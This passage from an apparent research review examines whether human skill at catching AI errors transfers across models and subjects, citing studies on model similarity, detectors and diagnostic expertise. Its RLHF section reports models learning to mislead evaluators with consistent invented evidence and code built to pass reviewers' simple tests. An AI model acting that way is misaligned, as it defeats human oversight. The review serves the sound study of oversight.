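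Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a more refined measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option, right or wrong, if each picked according to the probabilities it gives the options. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models are no more alike than their accuracies imply. If the two models in the earlier example answered four-option questions with complete confidence, their CAPA would range from 0.19, if they never gave the same wrong answer on their 120 shared failures, to 0.54, if they always did.

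Across more than 100 open-weight models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models had a higher average CAPA with models of similar ability from other developers. They also had nine models mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. They found that all nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for the marked models' accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen model they used marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

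The convergence may make more of a new model's mistakes familiar to an overseer who has to change models, but it also makes one model less useful for catching another's errors.

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. The rate expected by chance was 9.3%, so correlation added only 4 percentage points.

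The researchers then repeated the test with probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a hospital would learn much more from testing the two models it uses than from checking who made them.

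### The same question or the same kind of mistake

For an overseer, whether two models make the same kind of error matters more than whether they fail on the same item. If two models call functions that don't exist, even in entirely different programs, a reviewer who always checks that functions exist would catch both errors. But if two models summarize the same patient's record, and one invents a diagnosis while the other leaves out an allergy, a reviewer who had learned to catch the first mistake might well miss the second.

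*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) looked at both kinds of overlap in AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. The researchers' program read transcripts of 20 meetings and searched for natural questions that an assistant would answer badly, using earlier failures to decide what to ask next. They ran it separately against three OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counted as a failure.

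The searches found 1,047 failures. The researchers then put the same questions to all three models and to two from other developers, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B. All five models failed on 124 of the questions, or 11.8%. Their individual failure rates on this set ranged from 32% to 76%. Multiplying the five rates gives about 4.5%, the share of questions all five would be expected to fail if the models failed independently, so the actual share was between two and three times what chance would predict. This comparison is rough because the program had selected questions that at least one of the three OpenAI models failed.

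Weaker models were more likely to fail on questions that stronger models got wrong than the other way around. GPT-4.1 failed on 51% of the questions that GPT-5.2-chat got wrong, and GPT-4.1-mini failed on 54%. But GPT-5.2-chat failed on only 20% of the questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong and 17% of those that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong.

Most of this asymmetry seems to come from weaker models failing more often overall. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions in its own search, so 20% is about four times its usual rate. GPT-4.1 failed on 10.1% of the questions in its own search, so 51% is about five times its usual rate. Relative to each model's usual failure rate, the overlap is similar in both directions.

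The raw percentages still matter to someone whose employer upgrades from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2-chat. About half of the new model's failures would be on questions that the old model also got wrong, so her experience would cover at most about half of the errors she now has to catch. The new model would no longer fail on about 80% of the questions that the old model got wrong.

The models were more alike in how they failed than in which questions they failed. Khairy and colleagues used an AI model to sort the failures into eight categories, and all eight occurred in all three OpenAI models. The most common was turning a vague remark into a confident claim, which made up 25% to 29% of each model's failures. Other categories varied more. Crediting a statement to the wrong speaker accounted for 19.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures but 10.7% of GPT-5.2-chat's, while inventing or embellishing tasks for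 people to do accounted for 9.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's and 15.8% of GPT-5.2-chat's. An overseer moving between these models would need to check for the same kinds of failure, but in different proportions.

An AI model did the scoring, so some of these failures may not be real. In a separate test that used ratings by another company's model as the standard, 85% of the answers the scorer marked as failures were failures, and the scorer found 81% of all failures.

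### Rules learned on one model

The closest analogue to an overseer's rules of thumb comes from Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*. They collected bad outputs from five small open-weight models and had a larger model write short programs, called filters, to recognise patterns in them. One filter looked for three functions that don't exist in MLIR, a specialised language used in compilers. It alone caught 35% of one Qwen model's errors. The filter is much like the hospital reviewer's rule about invented functions, except that a computer applied it.

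The researchers then tested each model's filters on bad outputs from the other four models. The ratio in the table is the catch rate on other models divided by the catch rate on the filters' own model. It resembles a transfer ratio because both catch rates would be zero without filters.

| Task | Catch rate on own model | Catch rate on other models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of workplace conversations | 83.4% | 68.1% | 0.82 |
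| MLIR code | 69.4% | 24.4% | 0.35 |
| Molecules | 56.7% | 13.9% | 0.24 |
| TypeScript code | 68.6% | 65.3% | 0.95 |

The filters for summaries transferred well because the main error was easy to recognise. The models had to summarise conversations with a human resources department without revealing private details, and by far their most common failure was to give someone's name. A filter that looked for a phrase such as "named" followed by a capitalised word worked on nearly every model. This is only weak evidence that filters would transfer for medical summaries, where a missing allergy leaves no phrase for a filter to find.

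In MLIR and chemistry, the models could go wrong in many more ways, and they tended to make different errors. Filters from the largest Qwen model caught 85% of its own bad MLIR code, but only 23% and 12% of the bad code from two smaller Qwen models. Filters from a Llama model caught 45.5% of the largest Qwen model's errors because both models often gave functions the wrong number of inputs, so having an error in common mattered more here than having the same developer. Multiple-choice tests can't reveal such differences because they allow only a few wrong answers.

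The ratio of 0.95 for the programming language TypeScript is misleading. One filter rejected any output that began with blank space, because the smallest Qwen model had nearly always failed to write any code when its output began that way. But Google's Gemma model often put a blank line before good code, so the filter rejected most of Gemma's output, including its few errors. The filters had passed a check for false alarms on their own model's output, but this did not prevent false alarms on another model's output.

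A human reviewer could make the same mistake, because a cue that reliably indicates errors in one model's work may be common in another model's correct work. False alarms could also have inflated the figure for summaries, though probably by less, since most of those errors took the same form.

### Software that recognises AI writing

Automatic detectors of AI-written text learn their cues from examples. Researchers usually train them on human and AI texts, then test them on texts from other models or about other subjects.

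In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five such detectors on answers by people and by ChatGPT, then tested them on answers by five other models. They measured how likely a detector is to rate a random AI text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A detector built from the language model RoBERTa scored between 0.976 and 0.993 on the new models when the questions came from the same collection as the training texts. One built from DeBERTa, another language model, also did fairly well on that collection, but scored only between 0.499 and 0.607 on a second collection, whichever model had written the answers.

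The researchers attribute the fall to a change of domain, but more than two-thirds of the questions in the first collection came from the same Reddit forum as those in the second. The detector may have relied on something more trivial than subject matter, such as how each collection formatted its texts. In a related test on the second collection, it flagged every AI text but distinguished AI texts from human ones barely better than chance.

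In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026), detectors trained on one model's writing mostly worked on other models' writing too, but those trained on Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text by Llama. Accuracy fell more when the type of text changed. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news articles, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on product reviews or on questions and answers did better on news.

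Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) found in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* that detectors with high scores on a standard test did substantially worse when either the subject or the AI model changed. The features of style that the detectors relied on most also differed markedly between the two sets of training texts.

Although these detectors are not people, their failures show why overlap between AI systems makes transfer possible but does not make it likely. When a detector is trained on one model's writing, nothing in the training favors features that many models share over that model's quirks if both work equally well. An overseer who has worked with only one model is in a similar position. The hospital's reviewer may have caught invented functions by looking them up in the documentation, which would work with any model that invents functions, or by noticing an odd naming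 style that only the old model used. Her catch rate on the old model could be the same either way.

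## Does skill gained on one model work on another?

The most direct test would be to train people to catch one language model's errors, then measure how many of a second model's errors they catch without further practice. A search of research published since mid-2024 found no such experiment. Xia and colleagues used this design, but to test software that detects AI-written text. To test people this way, researchers would need labelled errors from at least two models and an untrained comparison group.

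People can learn one system's errors by using it, at least if they know enough about the material. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people played a question-answering game with a speech translation system and gradually learned what kinds of errors it tended to make. Fluent and intermediate speakers of the source language improved consistently, but people with only a basic grasp of it struggled. Missing content and garbled sounds were the easiest signs of error to notice, and topic-related errors were the hardest. The study did not then test participants on a second system.

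The rest of the evidence is less direct. Some studies asked the same people to recognise the output of several AI systems, which tests their ability to judge authorship. Others asked people to find errors made by two versions of one model, but did not first train those people on either version.

### Five readers and three models

The best authorship study is by Russell and colleagues. In its first experiment, five people who often used AI for writing could easily recognise articles by GPT-4o. The same five then read four more batches of 60 articles, each with 30 from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that an AI had written from the same headlines. For every article, they gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of explanation, and nobody told them which verdicts were wrong.

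Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, wrote the AI articles in the second batch. GPT-4o again wrote those in the third, but the researchers had the model paraphrase them sentence by sentence and use real people's names. The fourth batch used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the fifth, the researchers "humanised" o1-pro's writing by giving the model a guide to the readers' clues and telling it to avoid them.

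The table gives the percentage of AI articles each reader detected, with the false alarm rate on human articles in brackets. Both are rounded to whole numbers.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| Annotator 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
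| Annotator 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| Annotator 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Annotator 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Average | 93 (3) | 94 (10) | 95 (4) | 79 (3) | 74 (7) |
| Majority vote | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

The average detection rate fell from 92.7% on GPT-4o articles to 79.3% on o1-pro articles and 74% on humanised o1-pro articles. Nearly all of the fall came from Annotator 3. The other four annotators averaged 94.2% on GPT-4o, 95% on o1-pro and 92.5% on humanised o1-pro.

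The Claude batch is the clearest case of a switch between developers. Only Annotator 5 had used Claude before, yet three of the other four detected at least 96.7% of Claude's articles. We can't calculate a proper transfer ratio, because the people without experience of AI writing read only the GPT-4o batch. If they would have done just as badly on Claude, the ratio for d' would be about 0.85. That is much higher than the roughly one quarter that carried over in the early experiments on arithmetic and botany, but the comparison is loose because no one assigned these annotators to practise.

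When the articles changed, detection rates fell further for most of the software that Russell and colleagues tested than for the human readers. GPTZero, a commercial detector, found every GPT-4o article but only 77% of the o1-pro articles and 47% of the humanised ones. GPT-4o, given a guide to the readers' clues, detected 80% of the o1-pro articles but only 3.3% of the humanised ones. The humanised articles were written to avoid those clues, so GPT-4o's low score on them is unsurprising. But four of the people who had supplied the clues still detected at least 87% of the humanised articles, so they probably knew more than they had managed to write down.

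### Two readers whose cues let them down

Annotator 2 made one mistake on the 60 articles in the GPT-4o batch and 15 mistakes on the Claude batch, missing six AI articles and wrongly flagging nine human ones. Since misses and false alarms both rose, Annotator 2 was worse at telling AI articles from human ones, and had not just changed the threshold for flagging them. Annotator 2 relied more than the others on words that AI overuses, and did not know which words Claude overuses. Knowing which words one model overuses is a very narrow skill, and the theory of identical elements predicts that it will transfer only to models that overuse the same words. On o1-pro, which comes from the same company as GPT-4o, Annotator 2 made six mistakes.

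Annotator 3 had no trouble detecting Claude's articles but detected only five of the 30 o1-pro articles and none of the humanised ones. The false alarm rate stayed near zero, so this reader's readiness to flag human writing had not noticeably changed. The o1-pro articles no longer looked suspicious to Annotator 3, who took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author. The model uses all of these often. Annotator 3 mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the second and third batches, but in 67% of those for o1-pro and 83% of those for the humanised articles.

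Annotator 3 gave more weight to signs that a person had written the text than to signs that an AI had, and an overseer could easily make the same kind of mistake. A reviewer who treats a precise dose or a hedged diagnosis as a sign that a medical summary is correct can be misled once a new model includes these whether or not the summary is right. An outdated sign of correctness can do more harm than an outdated sign of error, which may only stop helping, because it can make her overlook other evidence.

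Some of the other readers' cues lasted better. Annotator 4 looked at whether an article flowed, had specific details and seemed to have a purpose. Annotator 5 looked at whether quotations sounded like speech. Only Annotator 1 noticed that models reuse names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones, which shows that models from rival companies can share a specific quirk. o1-pro didn't share it and tended to use the names of real people. Annotator 1 still detected 96.7% of the o1-pro articles, so they must have had other cues.

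The readers as a group seem to have noticed that the work was getting harder. Their average confidence fell from 4.39 on GPT-4o to 4.21 on o1-pro, and they gave the lowest possible confidence rating to 15% of their verdicts on the humanised batch. A fall in confidence after an upgrade might be a useful warning for an employer, but the level of confidence is less useful, since readers who did no better than guessing on GPT-4o still averaged 4.03.

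### Why the majority vote held up

The majority vote, which needs at least three of the five readers to agree, misjudged one article out of 300. Most of this is arithmetic. If each of five people detects a share p of the AI articles, and their misses are unrelated, the majority detects

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right. When p is 90%, the majority detects 99.1%. The same formula applies to false alarms, so if each person wrongly flags 10% of the human-written articles, the majority flags 0.9%. A vote can therefore raise the detection rate and lower the false alarm rate at the same time, which one person can't do by changing their own threshold.

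One very poor reader does little to lower the majority's detection rate. If the five readers' misses were unrelated, their actual rates for o1-pro, including Annotator 3's 16.7%, would give the majority a detection rate of about 99%. The real figure was 96.7%, or one miss in 30. For the humanised articles, the same calculation gives about 97%, and the majority detected all of them.

But the calculation assumes that the readers' misses are unrelated, and people who learned from the same model may well share cues. If two more readers had treated informality as a sign of human writing, the majority would have missed most of o1-pro's articles. The one article the vote got wrong is consistent with this. The three readers who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure found too little in either to call it AI-written, and they outvoted the other two. Voting also lowers the detection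 rate when most readers are failing. If each of the five detected only 40% of the articles, the majority would detect about 32%.

This suggests that five overseers with different habits are much safer against a new model than five who took the same course. Using a group is also expensive, since each reader managed 8 to 12 articles an hour and each group verdict therefore took roughly half an hour of paid time in total.

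### What five people can and cannot show

These results show that someone can learn to recognise AI writing mainly from exposure to ChatGPT, without formal training, and apply that skill to another company's model and to a new type of model. They don't show how common such people are, because Russell and colleagues sought out people who were good at it. In a pilot with five people, one did nearly perfectly. The researchers then recruited ten more with a similar background in writing or editing and experience of editing AI text. Five of the ten passed a short test of hard articles, and four of those five correctly judged at least 54 of the 60 articles in the GPT-4o batch.

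So experience alone was not enough for six of the ten, although the short test had only five questions and was deliberately hard. The study also does not show that experience caused the skill, because people with a good ear for prose may both enjoy editing AI text and be good at spotting it.

The first batch was used as an entrance exam, and people chosen for a high score have usually had some luck. We would therefore expect them to do slightly worse on the next test even if their skill transferred perfectly. As a group, four of the five did no worse on o1-pro, which makes the case for transfer a little stronger. But each rate rests on only 30 articles. A reader who detects 28 of 30 (93%) could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 79% to 98%. Everyone also read the batches in order from GPT-4o to humanised o1-pro, so practice could have hidden some of the added difficulty.

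The larger limitation is that the readers were trying to identify AI-written text, not find errors. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy because it didn't seem to be an important cue for their readers. Annotator 4's habit of asking whether details are specific might help with finding errors, but Annotator 1's habit of treating the name Sarah as a sign of AI writing would not.

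### Larger groups, and faces

Studies of ordinary people are much larger, but they are weaker evidence about transfer because the participants had little skill to transfer. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to rate short pieces of news from 0 (certainly machine-written) to 1 (certainly human-written). Average ratings for all six models, which included GPT-4o and some small open-weight models, fell between 0.44 and 0.55. The researchers conclude that people's failure to recognise AI text does not depend on the model.

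I put limited weight on this. About 98% of the texts were by AI, which leaves fewer than 50 judgments of human writing for comparison. The counts are also hard to reconcile, since 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is about two each, yet the paper gives a median of 12. Even if the numbers are right, failing equally on six models doesn't show that skill transfers. It would be more informative to know whether the participants who did better on one model also did better on another.

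A newer model can be harder to recognise than an older one. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people's ability to detect AI text fell between GPT-2 and GPT-3. A search found no tests of people's ability to detect text from models released in 2026. The newest model in the work by Russell and colleagues dates from late 2024, and all six in the work by Loth and colleagues are from 2024 or earlier. The same readers may therefore not recognise today's models as reliably.

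With images, the type of generator can matter a great deal. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) showed 184 people 32 faces, half of them real. Some of the synthetic faces came from a GAN (generative adversarial network), in which one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real photographs. The others came from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step.

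Before any training, people flagged about 89% of the diffusion faces but only 25% of the GAN faces. They also flagged about 22% of the real faces, so they could barely tell the GAN faces from photographs. Faces from the diffusion model, the newer generator, were much easier to catch. Someone who had seen only those faces could reasonably consider themselves an expert and still be almost unable to spot GAN faces.

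Half of the participants then had a short training session. Their detection rate for GAN faces rose to 63%, while the untrained group's stayed at 24%. False alarms on real faces also rose, from 21% to 37%. For GAN faces, d' calculated from these averages rose from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the trained participants became somewhat better at telling fake faces from real ones, as well as more suspicious. For diffusion faces, d' stayed at about 2.0, even though the detection rate rose from 89% to 95%. The session covered flaws that both kinds of generator can produce, so it did not test whether training on one helps with the other. Each half of the experiment contained only four faces from each tool, and Rehman and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about diffusion models in general.

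### When a new model is harder to check

An overseer can keep all her skill and still catch fewer errors if the new model's errors are harder to see. The first systematic demonstration with people was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which measured whether people could find errors.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to score well with the reward model. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this process can reward the model for producing such answers.

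Wen and colleagues compared models before and after this training on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could check by running it on their own tests. None of the participants knew which version of the model they were checking.

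For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of arguments on that task, and the other learned from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
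|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After retraining, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance on the reading task. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes on the retrained model, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the retrained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the retrained model and wrote slightly more tests.

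The evaluators' explanations show how RLHF changed the models' answers. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or made up evidence unrelated to the question. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was relevant. The programming model's faulty programs usually failed the first test a student wrote before RLHF, but could pass all of the student's tests afterwards. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that students tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

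Transfer is particularly difficult when developers train a model on people's approval, or on an imitation of it, because this training is most likely to remove the errors people know how to catch and leave the ones their usual checks miss. The hospital's reviewer could find that the new model passes all her favourite tests because earlier reviewers used the same ones. However, the study does not show that practice on the old version made people worse on the new one, because nobody mastered the old version first.

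### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that much of the effect could come from faults in how the models were trained. On the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward correct answers only by accident. The language model received only the first few hundred tokens of it. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it rated 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from them. On such questions, a model can do little except guess and sound convincing.

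Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, this time giving both models the whole passage, using a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original run. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not rerun the task-specific version, the programming task or the human study. They found milder faults in the original programming task, such as cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect.

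*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from members of the original team. They say that cutting inputs short is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters who have no time to read it. I think the critics' argument is stronger. The original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either choice, and a developer who noticed that a model couldn't see most of the text it was answering questions about would normally fix it.

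However, the critique does not overturn an important finding for overseers. The same people, making at least as much effort, caught far fewer errors from one version of a model than from another that was about equally accurate. It is now unclear how often ordinary training produces such a version. The programming result is more worrying because the critics did not overturn it and because developers can easily reward a model for passing simple tests.

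Other evidence points in the same direction without depending on that training set-up. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Early models often avoided the question, either by refusing or by giving a reply that didn't address it. Later models were right more often, but they also gave far more wrong answers that looked sensible, and people checking the answers often missed the errors on difficult questions.

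Avoidant answers are the easiest failures to catch, so an overseer who moved to a later model would have lost her most reliable cue. Zhou and colleagues also found that the models still failed on some easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, so an overseer couldn't safely skip the easy cases after an upgrade, however well the new model handled hard ones. The finding describes how models changed up to 2023 more than it describes current systems.

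In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which can hide factual errors. If a new model writes longer answers with more citations, people who use these cues will trust it more, even if it is no more accurate.

### Updates that make the AI better and the team worse

A new model can cause trouble because its errors are in new places, even if they are no harder to see. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied systems that make predictions for a person to accept or override. To do this well, the person has to learn when the system tends to be wrong. An update can make the system more accurate overall but introduce errors where the person has learned to trust it, so the two together do worse than before.

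Suppose the hospital's old model made errors in 100 of every 1,000 summaries, all of them for patients with kidney disease. The reviewer knew this, checked those summaries closely and caught 90 of the 100. The hospital then installs a model that makes only 60 errors per 1,000 summaries, 20 for kidney patients and 40 scattered among everyone else. She still catches 18 of the 20, but only 4 of the other 40, because she has learned to skim those summaries. Although the new model makes 40% fewer errors, the number she misses rises from 10 to 38.

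Her skill at reading kidney summaries has transferred perfectly in this example. The problem is her knowledge of where not to look, which used to be correct and saved her a lot of time. A formal test would probably miss this, because she would read every summary in it carefully.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits with users' earlier experience. On data from three high-stakes domains, they found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

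training loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for new errors

A new error is one that the updated system makes on a case the old one got right. Setting λ to zero gives the usual update, while raising it makes the system's errors more familiar but may make it less accurate overall. In the example above, a hospital would gladly give up some accuracy to avoid the 40 scattered errors.

The right trade-off between compatibility and accuracy differs between users, because each has seen a different part of the system's behaviour. A user who has never met a kidney patient has no expectations of how the system handles them, so an update can't break any. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off a great deal for some and very little for others.

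The method is harder to apply to a language model. A prediction about a patient is either right or wrong, so a developer can list the cases that the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong. A new summary can differ from the old one in every sentence, and someone would have to read both to decide which errors are new. The developer also has many customers, whose reviewers have learned to skim different things. A hospital could do part of this work itself by keeping a few hundred old summaries that its reviewers had checked, running the same records through the new model, and looking for errors in the places where the old model had been reliable.

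## Does skill carry over from one subject area to another?

An overseer who switches subjects, unlike one whose employer switches models, may no longer understand the material she checks. A skilled reviewer of AI-written code who starts reviewing AI-written contracts already knows that language models invent things, so she may look up every court case the model cites. But she probably won't notice that a clause is unenforceable in the client's state, because it reads to her like any other clause.

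How far an overseer's skill carries over to a new subject depends on how much checking relies on knowledge of the subject. Much of the evidence comes from studies of chess players, medical specialists and children learning to program. Those studies didn't involve AI, so they didn't measure how well people recognise AI writing or find AI errors. A smaller group of experiments gave doctors wrong advice that seemed to come from an AI, which does provide evidence about whether people notice errors.

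### Experts just outside their own field

Serious chess players specialise in certain openings, the sequences of moves that begin a game, and each opening leads to its own kinds of position. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) asked expert players of similar general skill to recall positions and solve problems from inside and outside their own openings. On their own openings, the experts did about as well as players one standard deviation stronger, which is roughly the gap between an average member of a group and someone who outperforms 84% of it.

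In positions from their own openings, the players also considered fewer moves and followed each one further than they did in other positions. An overseer working in an unfamiliar subject may similarly check everything only briefly because she can't tell which sentences need more attention.

Bilalić and colleagues concluded that looking for general problem-solving strategies to teach future experts is unlikely to succeed. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since it compared what players already knew and did not try to teach them anything. A player outside a favourite opening also still knows the rules, common tactics and how to win an endgame. Code and medicine have much less in common than two chess openings, so performance probably drops more when someone moves between them.

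Doctors who work outside their specialty also tend to do worse. Rikers, Schmidt and colleagues gave heart specialists and lung specialists four cases, two from each field. Both groups were faster and more accurate in their own field. The researchers found no significant difference in how much the doctors remembered of the cases or how they explained the symptoms, but with only four cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. If the same holds for reviewers, one working in the wrong subject might give equally convincing reasons for worse verdicts, and a manager would find that hard to spot.

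Estimates of how much accuracy drops outside a doctor's specialty vary widely. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, 54 specialists were right on 66.3% of cases from their own specialty and 63.9% of other cases. The margins of error allow for anything from no drop to one of more than ten points. *The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia* reports a much larger gap, with a non-specialist right on 11 of 27 cases (41%) and a lung specialist right on 20 (74%). These were different doctors, so some of the gap may come from individual ability rather than specialty. The type of case probably matters too, since the most common complaint in the first study was chest pain, which every doctor learns about.

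In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), 32 doctors from four branches of internal medicine each worked through four cases and tended to "pull" cases from other fields towards their own. These errors look like negative transfer. A programmer reviewing medical summaries may similarly look for coding errors, such as a value in the wrong place, and miss a poor clinical judgment. *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* argues that specialists outside their area diagnose less efficiently than generalists, so a reviewer with the wrong specialty may do worse than one with no specialty.

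People also do worse on cases that fall partly outside their field. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, GPs and psychiatrists watched eight videos of patients and were worse at detecting illnesses when a case combined a physical and a mental one. Across all the cases with more than one illness, they missed the combination 71% of the time. The hospital's reviewer has a similar problem when a summary is mostly dates and doses she can check but includes one line of clinical judgment she can't.

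### Teaching children to debug

In the early 1980s, many teachers hoped that programming would teach children to think. The usual language was Logo, in which a child types commands that move a "turtle" on a screen to draw shapes. Education Week (1983) reported on studies at the Bank Street College of Education, where Roy Pea found that children who learned Logo did not develop unusual problem-solving skills that they could use elsewhere. Pea recommended that teachers explain how to apply what the children had learned.

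The psychologists David Klahr and Sharon Carver took this approach with debugging. Debugging means finding and correcting the fault in a set of instructions, so it is closer to overseeing than most school subjects are. Their group first found that children in two ordinary Logo courses did not pick up effective debugging skills by discovery. Such courses may have produced so little transfer because the children had not learned the skill.

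The researchers then worked out what a good debugger does and taught children to do it step by step. The children learned to compare the result with the intended one, describe the difference, think of mistakes that could cause it, work out where in the program such a mistake would be, and test the correction. Klahr and Carver reported in 1988 that children who had learned this procedure also used it on written instructions that had nothing to do with computers. For example, if a set of directions leaves a traveller one street too far north, a child following the procedure would look for a wrong or missing turn near the end instead of rereading every line from the top.

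None of the steps is specific to turtles or commands, so the procedure is an element that Logo programs and travel directions share. A child who has only tinkered with Logo may have learned that a certain drawing needs a turn of 120 degrees, which doesn't help with directions. Similarly, later work on Logo found that making children reflect on their work during lessons helped them transfer debugging and summarising, but not skills the lessons had not specifically targeted.

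One way debugging is easier than overseeing is that the child knows something went wrong and can see what the result should have been. The hospital's reviewer has a summary that reads well and no correct version to compare it with. Most of the procedure helps her only after she notices a discrepancy, and noticing one may require medical knowledge.

### Twenty-five minutes of statistics

Learning a rule about evidence can help people notice a problem. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a larger random sample is more likely to resemble the population it comes from. Their first experiment had 347 participants, 229 adults and 118 high school students. Some read an explanation and watched a researcher draw samples of red and blue gumballs from an urn. Some read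 three worked examples, some did both, and the rest got a one-sentence definition or no training.

Everyone then wrote answers to three kinds of everyday problems. Some involved obvious chance, as in a story about a man who judges two slot machines after playing them for a few minutes. Others were about measurable things, such as which make of car needs fewer repairs. The rest were about matters of taste, such as which college a student would like. The table shows how often people reasoned statistically and how often they did so well when they tried.

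| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

The second column matters because a course could easily have taught people to say "small sample" about everything, in which case they would have used statistics more often but no better.

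All the worked examples concerned measurable things, but they helped just as much with problems about slot machines and colleges. The transfer ratio was therefore about 1, compared with between a sixth and a third in the early experiments on botany and arithmetic. One likely reason is that people already had a rough version of the rule. Even without training, they used some statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers, so they only had to sharpen an idea and learn how widely it applies. The botany pupils, by contrast, were learning what to look for in a plant.

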